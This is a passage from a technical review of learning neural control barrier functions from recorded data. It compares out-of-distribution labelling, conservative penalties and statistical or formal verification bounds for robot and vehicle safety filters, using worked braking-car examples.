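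They detect unfamiliar states with a network that outputs two scores. Training pushes the first score above 0.1 on safe states and below 0.1 on unsafe ones, and does the same for the second score with a threshold of 0.9. If both scores are 0.5, the state passes the first threshold but fails the second, so the program rejects it. Another network, the actor, learns to choose the control that leads to the highest $h$ among familiar next states. If the chosen control leads to a state that has $h > 0$ and passes both thresholds, the program labels the original state safe. Otherwise it labels the original state unsafe, on the grounds that no other control would have done better.

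The accuracy of this labelling method depends on what else is in the log. A car 16 m from the wall at 12 m/s can stop, and after 0.15 s of full braking it is at 14.3 m and 11.3 m/s, which is still safe. If other drivers in the log braked hard from similar states, the program can match this next state to the logged data and label the original state safe. If they all braked gently, the next state is unfamiliar and the program wrongly labels the original state unsafe.

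The actor also changes which control the derivative term uses. Castañeda and colleagues apply the term to every recorded control. Yu and colleagues argue that this is wrong when the data comes from several drivers, because a CBF needs only one control that satisfies the condition. They apply the term to the actor's control instead. The braking car example supports their argument. A driver who coasts past 20 m at 12 m/s and brakes fully from 15 m stops in time, but at 20 m the correct function with $\alpha(h) = h$ requires braking of at least 2.7 m/s². Training on that driver's coasting would therefore penalise the correct function.

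Yu and colleagues tested the method on a real wheeled robot moving among pedestrians at up to 0.22 m/s. The data was 40 minutes of manual driving, about 25 of which were failures. At each step the robot sampled controls, discarded those that led to unfamiliar states or states with negative $h$, and chose the remaining control that made the most progress. They ran each method 30 times.

| Method | Successful runs |
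|---|---|
| Barrier with label spreading | 93.3% |
| Plain neural CBF | 46.7% |
| Potential field (obstacles repel the robot) | 80.0% |
| ROS 1 navigation software | 80.0% |
| ROS 2 navigation software | 86.7% |

The gain over the plain neural CBF is large, with 28 successful runs against 14. The lead over the ROS 2 software is only two runs, which could easily be chance. The hardware test also doesn't separate the effect of label spreading from the effects of the actor and the other changes to training. In simulation, though, learning was noticeably slower when Yu and colleagues removed the familiarity check from the labelling.

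In all the method's failures on the robot, pedestrians moved in ways the training data had not covered. Detecting unfamiliar states in advance did not prevent these failures. One possible reason is that the two scores measure how confidently a classifier separates safe examples from unsafe ones, and a classifier can be confident far from its data. Another is that a pedestrian can put the robot in an unfamiliar state whatever the robot does.

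### A penalty instead of a label

Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, also simulate random actions from recorded states. They add a penalty that lowers $h$ at the resulting states relative to the recorded ones, rather than labelling the resulting states unsafe. Their data must include labelled safe and unsafe states. They call the trained function a conservative control barrier function.

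The penalty adapts conservative Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that stops a learner from overrating actions it has never seen. Let $x$ be a recorded safe state and $x^+$ the state that followed it in the recording. The program samples $n$ actions uniformly and uses a learned model to predict the states they lead to, $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The penalty for $x$ is

$$P(x) = \tau \ln\Big(e^{h(x^+)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{h(x_i)/\tau}\Big) - h(x^+).$$

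The first term is a soft maximum. The sum inside the logarithm is at least its largest exponential and at most $n+1$ times that, so the term lies between the largest value of $h$ and that value plus $\tau \ln(n+1)$. A smaller $\tau$ brings it closer to the true maximum. Its derivative with respect to $h(x_i)$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{h(x_i)/\tau}}{e^{h(x^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{h(x_j)/\tau}},$$

with a matching expression for $x^+$. These shares are positive and add up to one, so gradient descent pushes every value down, and the highest values most strongly.

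For example, suppose $\tau = 1$, the recorded next state has $h = 1$, and two sampled actions lead to states with $h = 2$ and $h = 0$. The shares are 0.24 for the recorded state and 0.67 and 0.09 for the sampled ones. The subtracted term, $-h(x^+)$, adds $-1$ to the recorded state's derivative, making it $-0.76$. Gradient descent would then raise $h$ at the recorded state, which could shrink the penalty almost to zero without lowering the sampled values.

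Tabbara and Sibai prevent this by detaching the subtracted term, so training treats it as a constant. The recorded state's derivative is then 0.24, which pushes its value down slightly, and training can reduce the penalty only by lowering values of $h$. The other parts of the loss keep $h$ positive at safe recorded states. Because the soft maximum has no lower limit, its weight $w_c$ determines how far $h$ falls elsewhere.

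Detaching made no real difference when the program had the robot's position, but when the program had only images, detaching cut the average collision rate from 46.7% to 1.3%. A plain filter trained with no penalty had a rate of 14.0%, so adding the penalty without detaching made collisions more frequent.

### The head-to-head tests

In the image-based test, a robot has to reach a goal without hitting a round obstacle, using overhead images of the scene. Tabbara and Sibai paired each filter with three controllers: a simple one that heads for the goal, a policy cloned from all the data, and one cloned from only the safe runs. Each cell gives the percentage of episodes with at least one collision, then the percentage that reached the goal, over 50 runs per pair.

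| Controller | No filter | Plain | Conservative | In-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-seeking | not reported | 20.0 / 34.0 | 4.0 / 58.0 | 80.0 / 94.0 |
| Cloned, all data | 36.0 / 98.0 | 6.0 / 68.0 | 0 / 86.0 | 14.0 / 96.0 |
| Cloned, safe data | 22.0 / 92.0 | 16.0 / 78.0 | 0 / 94.0 | 10.0 / 98.0 |
| Average | 29.0 / 95.0 | 14.0 / 60.0 | 1.3 / 79.3 | 34.7 / 96.0 |

The in-distribution filter looks worse than no filter on average only because the unfiltered average leaves out the goal-seeking controller. With the two cloned controllers alone, the in-distribution filter lowers the collision rate from 29% to 12%, and the plain filter lowers it to 11%. The in-distribution filter fails mainly with the goal-seeking controller. Tabbara and Sibai write that it generally performs better than the plain filter in this task, but it is better only at reaching the goal, not at avoiding collisions.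 The conservative filter has the fewest collisions with every controller.

They also tested Swimmer and Hopper, two simulated robots that earn a reward for moving forward but must not exceed a speed limit. The cost is the number of time steps spent over the limit, divided by 20. The table shows the average cost over five controllers.

| Robot | No filter | Plain | Conservative | In-distribution |
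|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1.49 | 2.34 | 0.59 | 5.1 |
| Hopper | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 2.23 |

On Swimmer, the plain filter makes the robot less safe by raising the average cost, though the increase comes from two of the five controllers, with widely varying results. The conservative filter lowers the cost for all five, and the average reward falls only from 0.32 to 0.30. Tabbara and Sibai count a cost below 1 as safe, but a cost of 0.59 still means about 12 steps over the limit in each episode. A valid CBF would prevent all such steps for a robot that starts inside the CBF's safe set.

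The tuning probably favours the conservative filter over the plain one. On these two robots, Tabbara and Sibai chose the best penalty settings for each of three trained barriers. They tuned the in-distribution method's density threshold in the same way, but the plain filter has no corresponding setting. In a separate comparison, a larger network lowered the in-distribution method's cost on Hopper at all three thresholds, but the results on Swimmer were mixed. The average cost did not fall below the unfiltered average at any of those thresholds with either network size.

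### Why generated unsafe points spoiled the densely covered task

The in-distribution method did worst on the easiest task, the same kind of navigation but with the robot's position given directly. With the plain and conservative filters, the robot had no collisions in 500 runs with each controller and reached the goal in about 93% of them. With the in-distribution filter, it reached the goal in only 5.8% of runs on average. It rarely collided under the cloned controllers but collided in every run under the goal-seeking one.

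Tabbara and Sibai attribute this to how close together the recorded trajectories lie in this task, which means that a state generated from one trajectory often falls on another. The same conflict can arise in the braking-car example. The program labelled 34.8 m at 11.5 m/s unsafe because the driver approaching at 12 m/s would not have braked that hard. If the same driver also approached at 11.5 m/s, they would start braking at 33 m, so that recording would pass through the same state and label it safe.

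When a state is labeled both safe and unsafe, the loss weights determine which label $h$ follows. In this task, Tabbara and Sibai used a weight of 1.0 for safe examples and 1.2 for unsafe ones, with margins of 0.2. If the generated states cover a region in the same proportions as the recorded ones, then while $h$ is between −0.2 and 0.2, the safe term pulls it up with strength 1.0 and the unsafe term pulls it down with 1.2. Unless the derivative term changes this balance, $h$ settles at −0.2, and the filter forbids places that the robot visited safely. The conservative penalty had a weight of 0.5. Its shares add up to one for each recorded state, so under the same overlap it pulls $h$ down with an average strength of at most 0.5, which is too weak to overcome the safe term.

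Dense data cannot be the whole cause, because Castañeda and colleagues also had dense data, with 5,000 trajectories of 100 points in their room. The actions in the data may explain the difference. Their robot moved at random, and they discarded any trajectory that hit the obstacle or left the room. Every direction was therefore common in open space, and the unlikely actions were mostly those that led into the obstacle or out of the room. Tabbara and Sibai's robot headed for a goal, so at most positions a sideways step was unlikely but led to a place that other runs had crossed safely. The method tests whether an action is unusual, but an unusual action leads to an unusual state only if no other trajectory goes there. Neither group tested this explanation.

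Tabbara and Sibai also tried labelling every simulated neighbour unsafe, however likely the action. The average cost rose to between 6.6 and 6.9 on Swimmer and between 1.0 and 1.9 on Hopper, well above the unfiltered costs. These results support their preference for a penalty over labels. They are weaker evidence that more false labels always do more harm, because on Hopper with the smaller network, labelling every neighbour unsafe gave a lower cost than using any of the three density thresholds.

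### Why the published rates do not compare

Castañeda and colleagues report the percentage of time spent in collision, while Tabbara and Sibai report the percentage of episodes with any collision. In the corridor, 1.56% of the total time over 20 runs of 50 seconds each is about 16 seconds of collision. These could all have come from one run, which would be 5% of episodes, or been spread across all 20, which would be 100%. So the 1.56% does not contradict the 34.7% that Tabbara and Sibai measured for the same method.

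Each group also found that its own method performed best. A third group, Tayal and colleagues, also favour their own method, which learns only from recorded actions and so does not need to penalise unseen ones. But they had no reason to favour any of the other three methods over the others. On their steering task, 93.6% of episodes were safe with the conservative barrier, about one percentage point more than with the plain and in-distribution barriers. These differences are about the same size as the variation between training runs, so the conservative method's large advantage may not carry over to other tasks.

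Tayal and colleagues also criticise conservative barriers for substantially underestimating the safe region. Their own results give little support for this, because the conservative barrier has a safe-set volume of 90.9% and theirs has 92.6%. The criticism fits the in-distribution barrier better, since its safe-set volume is 83.3%.

### When unfamiliar and unsafe come apart

A state's absence from the data is a good sign that it is unsafe when the demonstrations cover nearly all of the safe region. Castañeda and colleagues' demonstrations in a room come close to this because their robot can stop instantly and wandered at random, so the main gaps in the data are the places it must not go.

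With a cautious demonstrator such as the gentle driver, most unfamiliar states near the data are safe, and a filter that avoids them is needlessly restrictive. Avoiding scenes that only look unfamiliar can also be too restrictive. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a filter that keeps a robot from spilling a bag of sweets, trained only with red Skittles bags on a wooden table. It still prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. A rule against unfamiliar images might have stopped the robot needlessly in both cases. With a bag of M&Ms, however, the filter reacted before the spill but failed to prevent it. All of these scenes were new to the filter, so novelty alone did not distinguish the dangerous one.

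Familiar states can also be unsafe. A car 20 m from the wall at 12 m/s may appear in many recordings of hard braking on dry roads. If rain cuts the available braking to 3 m/s², the car needs 24 m to stop and will crash, but its distance and speed still look normal. Recordings selected only because they show no collisions can also contain unsafe states. A two-second clip that ends 10 m from the wall at 12 m/s shows no crash, so its last state would get a safe label. Random driving with the crashes removed worked for the robot in the room, but it would be dangerous for a car for this reason. For the corridor, Castañeda and colleagues collected the data by hand to make sure no recording ended on course for a wall.

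Giving known dangers and unfamiliar states the same label also discards information. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) criticises earlier filters for counting only safe trajectories as in-distribution, or for using uncalibrated detectors of unfamiliar states. A machine that must choose between a recorded crash and a state it has never visited should usually choose the unvisited state, but a filter trained only to stay near safe data has no basis for preferring it.

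## How many samples are enough, and what each guarantee covers

Every method so far trains on finitely many states, but a safety filter also has to be right at states nobody sampled. To address this, researchers prove the barrier conditions at every state, test a grid dense enough to rule out violations between its points, or test random states and accept a small probability of error.

For small systems, the region proofs described earlier show whether the samples were enough. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) extends these proofs to larger networks than SMT solvers can handle, with any activation function. The number of state variables also limits verification. Zhang and colleagues, who built SEEV, write that verification remains intractable for high-dimensional systems, so the dispute about sampling mostly concerns those systems.

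### What a dense covering costs

Preciado's verifier and Robey and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 both use a Lipschitz constant to extend a condition from sampled points to every state between them. Samari, Abate and colleagues explain in their 2026 survey, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, that the conclusion involves no probability if the system is deterministic.

If every state must be within 0.05 of a grid point in each coordinate, the points can be 0.1 apart, so a unit cube with $n$ dimensions needs ten points per axis and $10^n$ in total. That is 100 points for two state variables and a trillion for twelve. At a million checks per second, the twelve-variable grid would take about 12 days.

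That figure is too low, because a Lipschitz constant is usually defined for straight-line distance. In twelve dimensions, the corner of a grid cell is $0.05\sqrt{12} \approx 0.17$ from its centre. Reducing that distance to 0.05 requires about three million times as many points, and the same computer would need about 95,000 years.

Forward invariance depends only on the boundary, so it is natural to cover only a thin layer there. The number of samples this saves depends on the shape of the safe set. The table compares the full grid with a layer one cell thick, first for a flat boundary straight across the cube, then for a safe set that fills nearly the whole cube, where the layer runs along all the cube's faces.

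| State variables | Whole cube | Flat boundary | Boundary along all faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 36 |
| 6 | 1 million | 100,000 | about 738,000 |
| 12 | 1 million million | 100,000 million | about 931,000 million |

Covering only a flat boundary takes a tenth as many cells, the same reduction as removing one state variable. With twelve variables, the layer along the faces contains 93% of the cells, so leaving out the interior removes only 7%.

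A covering proof also needs the barrier condition to hold with some margin. The exact function for the braking car has no margin on its boundary, so no grid is fine enough to prove it correct. Designing the function for slightly weaker brakes adds a margin, as it did for dReal, but this margin shrinks to zero as the car comes to rest.

### Testing random states

Now suppose training has finished, and someone draws $N$ new states independently and finds no violation. If the function were wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ or more of the distribution they came from, the chance of $N$ clean draws would be at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Setting this equal to a small number $\beta$ gives

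$$N = \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} .$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\beta = 10^{-6}$, $N$ is about 13,800. If all of those draws are clean, the violation probability is below 0.1% with confidence $1 - 10^{-6}$. The formula does not include the number of state variables, so a twelve-variable machine needs no more draws than the car.

The test states must be newly drawn, because a network can fit its training points perfectly and be wrong everywhere else. Repeated testing also weakens the guarantee. If a team retrains after each failed test and runs up to ten tests, each on new states, the chance that some bad function passes can be up to ten times as high, or $10^{-5}$.

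A test of this size can easily miss a small region. Suppose the function is wrong on a strip that fills 0.005% of the sampled volume. The chance that 13,800 draws all miss it is $0.99995^{13{,}800}$, or about 50%. Finding the strip with the original confidence would take about 276,000 draws, and even those could miss a smaller one.

In many dimensions, a region with this little volume can still be wide along every axis. With two state variables, a square that fills 0.005% of the volume spans 0.7% of each axis. With twelve, a box that fills the same fraction spans 44% of each axis. The bound is independent of dimension only because it measures volume, which becomes a poor guide to how likely a machine is to collide with something as the number of dimensions grows.

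The safe set can be a smaller fraction of the domain than the error tolerance. Liu and colleagues' learned set for the quadcopter filled at most 0.019% of the domain, so only two or three of 13,800 uniform draws would land in it. A function that was wrong at every state in that set and right everywhere else would still satisfy the 0.1% bound. Drawing the test states from inside the learned set, or from its boundary, avoids this problem.

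A controller can make matters worse by pushing the machine towards the boundary. The filter changes commands as little as possible, so if someone keeps commanding the car towards the wall, the car approaches through states where $h$ is close to zero. If a machine spends a fifth of its time in the faulty strip, it is there 4,000 times as often as uniform samples are, and a bound of 0.1% on uniform draws is not useful for judging its safety in operation.

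Nor can more draws reveal a wrong specification. If the failure set is missing from the conditions, a positive constant function passes every test.

### When the same samples train the function

New simulations are easy to run, but data from a real machine may be hard to collect, so researchers would like to use the same samples for training and for the guarantee. The scenario approach, a method from robust optimisation, allows this when the training problem is convex. The resulting guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that with high confidence the solution is wrong on only a small share of the distribution.

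*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) applies this to neural certificates. It first trains the networks in any convenient way, then adjusts part of the certificate with a linear program over sampled constraints. The number of samples has to satisfy

$$N \ge \frac{2\,(\ln(1/\beta) + d_v)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $d_v$ is the number of variables the program optimises. With 65 variables and the same $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ as before, this is about 158,000, more than eleven times the number of fresh draws. Optimising every weight in a large network would require far more, and the problem would no longer be convex.

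*Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) bounds the probability that a new run breaks the certificate by counting the training samples that determined the network, rather than the network's parameters. Suppose 1,000 recorded runs train a network, but training on just 20 of them would have produced exactly the same network. Those 20 are a compression set. If a new run breaks the certificate, adding it to the data would have changed the network, so it would have belonged to the compression set. This is unlikely because the new run comes from the same distribution as the others, and the smaller the compression set, the lower the bound.

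Their algorithm builds the compression set during training.

1. It normally follows the gradient of the loss on the worst run already in the set.
2. If a run with a higher loss has a gradient that points against that direction, the algorithm follows the new gradient and adds that run to the set.
3. If the final loss is still too high, it removes the whole compression set from the data, trains again on the remaining runs, and counts the removed runs towards the size of the set.

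The bound is therefore worse for harder problems. Rickard and colleagues used 1,000 runs and $\beta = 10^{-5}$, and averaged the results over five repeats. "Direct" is the bound from checking whether each run was safe, without learning a certificate.

| System | State variables | Certificate bound | Direct bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, all runs safe | 2 | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Linear system, all runs safe | 8 | 1.9% | 1.1% |
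| Benchmark with a larger failure set | 2 | 38.7% | 3.8% |

The eight-variable system has a lower certificate bound than the two-variable one, which supports the claim that dimension does not determine how demanding the problem is. Its certificate took 0.28 seconds to train, while the two-variable one took about two hours because the algorithm had to discard more runs. In the last row, about 1.3% of new runs were unsafe, so the certificate bound of 38.7% is very loose.

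If the goal is only to find the probability that a run is safe, the direct test is tighter and much faster than learning a certificate. A certificate is worth learning only if the function itself will be used. Rickard and colleagues hope to use theirs to design controllers, but so far the controller is fixed in advance and the guarantee covers a finite horizon, 100 steps in the benchmark.

The theorem assumes independent runs, a starting distribution that gives no single run positive probability, and initial network weights chosen without looking at the data. It also assumes that the sign conditions on the starting and failure sets hold exactly. In practice, Rickard and colleagues check these conditions on a dense set of generated points. These points are easy to generate because nobody has to run the system, but in eight dimensions this check has the covering problem again.

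Rickard and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier one that combines random samples with a Lipschitz constant. For a two-variable motor, the earlier method needed 257,149 samples to support a claim, with 99% confidence, that every run is safe. Their own method used 1,000 runs to bound the risk at 1% with the same confidence. This claim is weaker, so the difference in sample counts overstates the improvement. On a four-variable system, though, the earlier method could guarantee a confidence of only $10^{-30}$ even with $10^{19}$ samples, which is effectively no guarantee. The newer method's 2% risk bound from 1,000 runs is clearly more useful.

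### Conformal bounds for neural barriers

Conformal prediction sets a threshold by ranking errors on data not used in training. *CP-NCBF* (Tayal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applies it to neural CBFs with known dynamics. Each of $N$ independently sampled states gets a score equal to the function's largest violation of any of the three conditions there. The $l$-th largest score is the threshold $\hat q$. The share of the state space with scores at or below $\hat q$ follows a known probability distribution that depends only on $N$ and $l$. If $\hat q \le 0$, the function satisfies the conditions on at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of states, with confidence $1-\beta$.

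With $l = 1$, the threshold is the worst score and the requirement on $N$ reduces to $(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \beta$, which is the test for clean draws described above. A larger $l$ tolerates some violations. *Verification of neural reachable tubes via scenario optimization and conformal prediction* describes the same trade-off between tolerating outliers and the strength of the guarantee. For example, allowing ten violations at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\beta = 10^{-6}$ requires about 34,400 draws. But finding ten violations proves that the function is not a valid CBF, even if the bound holds.

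When $\hat q$ is positive, *CP-NCBF* retrains with a larger margin and recalculates the score. *CP-NCBF* used 20,000 training points for a three-variable ground vehicle and a six-variable aircraft, and 50,000 for an eight-variable quadruped. The comparison method, from *Learning a Formally Verified Control Barrier Function* (2024), limits the Lipschitz constants of the network and its derivatives and samples densely. That method used 54 million points for the ground vehicle and was feasible only up to five dimensions.

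The conformal method also gave the ground vehicle a larger safe set, at a stated safety level of 99.9%. Part of that gain comes from a weaker claim, since the dense method aims to cover every state. In simulated operation, the observed safety rates were close to the stated levels, but the theorem does not imply this because it limits only the share of sampled states with violations, not the share of runs that fail.

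*CPED-NCBFs* (MS, Dsouza and Prakash, 2025) uses conformal prediction to choose margins for Robey and colleagues' demonstration method, where margins based on Lipschitz constants can be very conservative. It calculates separate thresholds for the safe states, the unsafe layer and the states where the derivative condition applies. The table compares the percentage of safe runs for a wheeled vehicle with conformal margins and with fixed margins.

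| Method | 1,000 samples | 5,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margins | 90.5 | 98.1 | 99.7 |
| Conformal margins | 98.8 | 99.1 | 99.4 |

Conformal margins help most when data is scarce. With 10,000 samples, the fixed margins did better by 0.3 percentage points, but MS and colleagues simulated only 100 trajectories, too few to tell whether a difference that small is real.

These results are better evidence for the margins than for the guarantee. The theorem requires independent samples from each set, but consecutive states in a demonstration are strongly correlated. Splitting these states at random puts many test states right next to training states, so the scores look better than they would on a new demonstration. MS and colleagues' printed algorithm also retrains the network after calculating the thresholds, then returns the retrained network. That network needs a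 new test because the thresholds were calculated for the earlier one.

### States, steps and whole runs

A bound applies only to what was sampled, so sampling states gives a limit on the share of states with violations. In general, this can't be converted into a claim about runs. For example, if the violations lie in a strip across a room's only doorway, the strip may contain just 0.005% of all states, yet every run that leaves the room passes through it.

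Testing runs avoids the conversion. If 13,800 independent runs all stay safe, then, with the same confidence as before, fewer than 0.1% of runs fail, provided their starting states, commands and horizon are drawn the same way as in the test.

Another approach is possible for systems with random disturbances, because each step involves a new draw. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) distinguishes two one-step bounds. A pointwise bound holds with high confidence at any one state chosen in advance. This is not enough for a run, because the sampled disturbances may give a wrong bound at some of the many states the run visits. A uniform bound holds at all states at once, so it can be extended over several steps. To get a uniform bound with fewer samples, the paper uses only barrier functions that are linear in their parameters.

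If each step succeeds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ from every relevant state, then $K$ steps all succeed with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^K$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this bound is 95% over 50 steps and 37% over 1,000. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) keeps the bound from falling indefinitely by having the system reach a target set it can never leave. Only the steps before arrival then count toward the bound, and the barrier value limits how many of those steps remain.

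| Source of the bound | One sample | What the bound limits |
|---|---|---|
| *CP-NCBF* | a state from the whole state space | share of states that break a condition |
| MS and colleagues | a state from one of three sets | share of each set that breaks its condition |
| Rickard and colleagues | a whole run | probability that a new run breaks the certificate |
| The two PAC papers on stochastic systems | a disturbance | probability of failure in one step, then over several |

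### The objection, the reply and a deciding experiment

Researchers who favour proofs object that a probability bound still allows the rare errors that cause accidents. Samari and colleagues point out that even a deterministic system gets only a probabilistic guarantee, which they describe as having "two nested probability layers". The confidence $1-\beta$ accounts for the chance of an unlucky draw of samples, and a few more samples make $\beta$ tiny. The violation probability $\varepsilon$ matters more to them, because it permits real errors and reaches zero only with infinitely many samples.

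Papers that offer statistical guarantees mostly acknowledge that violations remain possible. *Training with Hard Constraints* calls its approach a principled way to verify high-dimensional systems, "albeit allowing a small chance of violation", and its safety claim holds only if the conditions are also satisfied in the small region the samples leave open. The argument for accepting this is that nobody can finish a proof for many of these systems, while a test with a known error rate is available now. That is a good reason to run the test but a weaker reason to trust a safety filter, because the usual bound applies to uniformly sampled states and a filter intervenes near the boundary of the safe set.

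Both sides need many restarts from chosen states, and Samari and colleagues note that this mainly suits simulators. Unsafe regions have to be sampled in a simulator, because it would be too dangerous to start a real car 10 m from a wall at 12 m/s to test a derivative condition.

An experiment on a cart-pole could show how much the objection matters for that system. A cart-pole has only four state variables, so a verifier can check the result.

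1. Train 100 barrier functions from different initial weights. For each, draw 13,800 fresh states from inside its safe set and keep the function only if none breaks a condition.
2. Run a complete verifier on every function that passes, and record where it finds violations.
3. Put each function in a safety filter and train a controller to make the pole fall despite the filter. Then run 13,800 new trials per function from random safe starts.
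4. Run the same trials with functions that the verifier has proved correct, to separate errors in the barrier from errors caused by the simulator's time steps.

If the verifier finds almost nothing, random testing has missed little on this system. If it finds violations but the hostile controller still causes no failures, the objection is correct about the function but has little practical effect here. If failure rates are well above 0.1% and the failures disappear with the proved functions, that would favour verification. The verifier would probably find something, since on several tasks Yang and colleagues' verifier found violations that their search had missed. It is much less clear whether a controller could exploit violations that 13,800 random draws had missed.

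## When the certificate holds only on the states already visited

Testing a learned barrier function on random states measures its accuracy only on the distribution those states came from, and a safety filter changes which states the machine visits as soon as it acts. Tabbara and Sibai point out that this happens because the filter's purpose is to alter the controls. The function can therefore be correct on every training state, and on held-out states from the same recordings, but wrong on states the machine reaches with the filter running.

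### How a filter leaves its training data

Suppose every recorded driver approaches the wall at 20 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² from 105 m out, and stops 5 m short. Let $h = d - v$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall and $v$ is the speed, and let $\alpha(h) = h$. On these recordings, $h$ never drops below 4 and the derivative condition always holds with a margin of at least 3. $h$ is also negative at every failure state. The training loss can therefore be zero, and held-out recordings of the same drivers would show no errors.

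If this function is used in a filter on a controller that never brakes, the filter's constraint is $u \ge 2v - d$. This requires no braking until the car is 40 m from the wall, which is exactly the distance it needs to stop under full braking. Even then, the constraint requires only light braking at first. The required braking reaches the full 5 m/s² about 0.36 s later, when the car is 33 m from the wall at 19 m/s and needs 36 m to stop. The car hits the wall at about 5.6 m/s.

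At 105 m, where every driver braked, $h$ is 85, so the filter does nothing and the car continues into combinations of distance and speed that appear in no recording. There, both $h$ and its gradient are extrapolations. At 33 m and 19 m/s, $h$ is 14, high enough for the filter to let the car keep going, but the correct function is −3. The gradient is also wrong, because slowing by 1 m/s raises $h$ by 1 but raises the correct function by about 4.

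A valid CBF would not have this problem, because the filter would keep the system inside the set. Tabbara and Sibai note that the proofs based on dense demonstrations assume the data covers the whole region where the system will operate. When nobody can check the whole region, errors can remain inside the set, and the filter can steer the system into them.

A standard remedy in simulation is to run the filter, label the states it visits, retrain, and repeat. In the first round the car crashes, and the next function is trained with labels for the states that led to the crash. Once further rounds stop changing the filter, the training states and the visited states come from the same distribution, so ordinary statistical bounds apply to the states the filter visits.

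With a real car, the early rounds could cause real crashes because the filter is only half-trained. Even uneventful runs take time and money. The two distributions also match only for the controllers used to collect the data, and a controller that pushes harder towards the wall will visit other states. Tabbara and Sibai tentatively suggest that a larger shift explains why an ordinary learned filter made the simulated Swimmer less safe.

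### A correct proof about the wrong brakes

The dynamics model has to extrapolate too. Suppose the gentle drivers press the brake pedal a third of the way down and slow at 2 m/s². A model that fits a straight line to this data predicts 6 m/s² for a fully pressed pedal. The real brakes follow that line only up to their maximum of 5 m/s².

When the car is 10 m from the wall and moving at 10.5 m/s, the model predicts that it can stop in 9.2 m. The car needs 11.0 m and hits the wall at about 3.2 m/s. A verifier that uses this model will certify $h = d - v^2/12$, because full braking in the model gives $\dot h = 0$ everywhere on the boundary. With the real brakes, full braking gives $\dot h = -v/6$, so $h$ falls at every boundary state where the car is moving. Among the certified states with $d$ up to 100 m and $v$ up to 30 m/s, about one in fifteen is unsafe. At 30 m/s, the certified stopping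 distance is 15 m too short.

Checking more states would not reveal the error, since every check uses the same model. The error affects only hard braking, so it does not show up in recordings of gentle braking, as with a missing term in the k-inductive certificates.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) surveys world models, which are learned models that predict how the surroundings will respond to an action. Because a wrong prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable, the survey argues that a safety analysis has to follow each prediction through to the decision it influences, and that predictive accuracy alone does not support a claim of safety.

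### Requiring safety under several models

Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, try to make repeated data collection safe from the first run. Their method starts without a model or recorded data, using a controller that is safe but achieves little. It trains a controller, a barrier function and a set of dynamics models together.

The models are neural networks with different random starting weights, all trained on the data collected so far. Each predicts a next state, and together the predictions form a set $\hat T(x)$. The barrier condition has to hold for every state in it:

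$$\text{if } h(x) \ge 0, \quad\text{then}\quad \min_{x' \in \hat T(x)} h(x') \ge 0 .$$

If three models predict that the car's deceleration under full braking is 4.8, 5.3 and 6 m/s², the condition has to hold even at 4.8 m/s². At that deceleration, the car would need 15 m to stop from 12 m/s, slightly more than the true 14.4 m.

As in Liu and colleagues' boundary search, the formula for $h$ contains the failure set:

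$$h(x) = 1 - \ln\!\big(1 + e^{f(x) - f(x_0)}\big) - b(x).$$

Here $f$ is a neural network, $x_0$ is the starting state, and $b$ is a hand-made function that is close to zero at most permitted states and above 1 on the failure set. $h$ is about 0.31 at $x_0$ and negative on the failure set whatever the network's weights, so training only has to establish the condition on next states.

Each round has four steps.

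1. The system tries random variations of its current controller. It uses a variation only if all the models predict that $h$ will stay non-negative, and otherwise falls back on the certified controller.
2. The models retrain on the new data.
3. A search looks for states inside the set that break the condition, and $h$ trains on them. The search takes gradient steps with added noise, which keeps the points spread over several bad regions where plain gradient search tends to collect them in one.
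4. The controller trains to earn more reward while still satisfying the condition.

The set grows over the rounds because the models' predictions move closer together as data accumulates, which makes the condition easier to satisfy. Another loss term discourages $h$ from falling below its value in the previous round.

Luo and Ma tested the method on four simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks with two to four state variables. In three of them, the highest rewards come from states near the edge of safety, such as a pole held at the steepest angle from which it can still balance. Their method had no safety violations in four runs of each task, while earlier methods had at least 80 unsafe runs on the pendulum. When Luo and Ma replaced the learned barrier with a hand-designed one, violations were frequent again and rewards were low.

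The models' agreement is weak protection by itself, since networks trained on the same gentle braking could all predict 6 m/s². Growing the set gradually probably matters more. A car that tries slightly harder braking in each round can discover the limit at 5 m/s² before its safety depends on braking at 6 m/s². Luo and Ma rely on such short extrapolation, and they acknowledge that the set of predictions is only a heuristic and that the method has no end-to-end guarantee. They also found it hard to learn a sufficiently accurate model in higher dimensions, even for states in the training data, and left those systems to later work.

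### Treating disagreement as failure

When a robot works from camera images, its world model predicts a latent state, a compressed list of numbers that represents the scene. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* gives an example of these predictions failing, in which a simulated car must avoid a rectangular region that its training data never entered. When the model predicts what happens as the car drives into the region, the predicted images show the car jumping to a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions learns that driving into the region is safe.

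Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar does not help, since the place the car jumps to is familiar. The method therefore checks the combination of current state and action. Several small networks each predict a probability distribution $p_k$ for the next latent state, and their disagreement is

$$u = H\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K p_k\Big) - \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K H(p_k),$$

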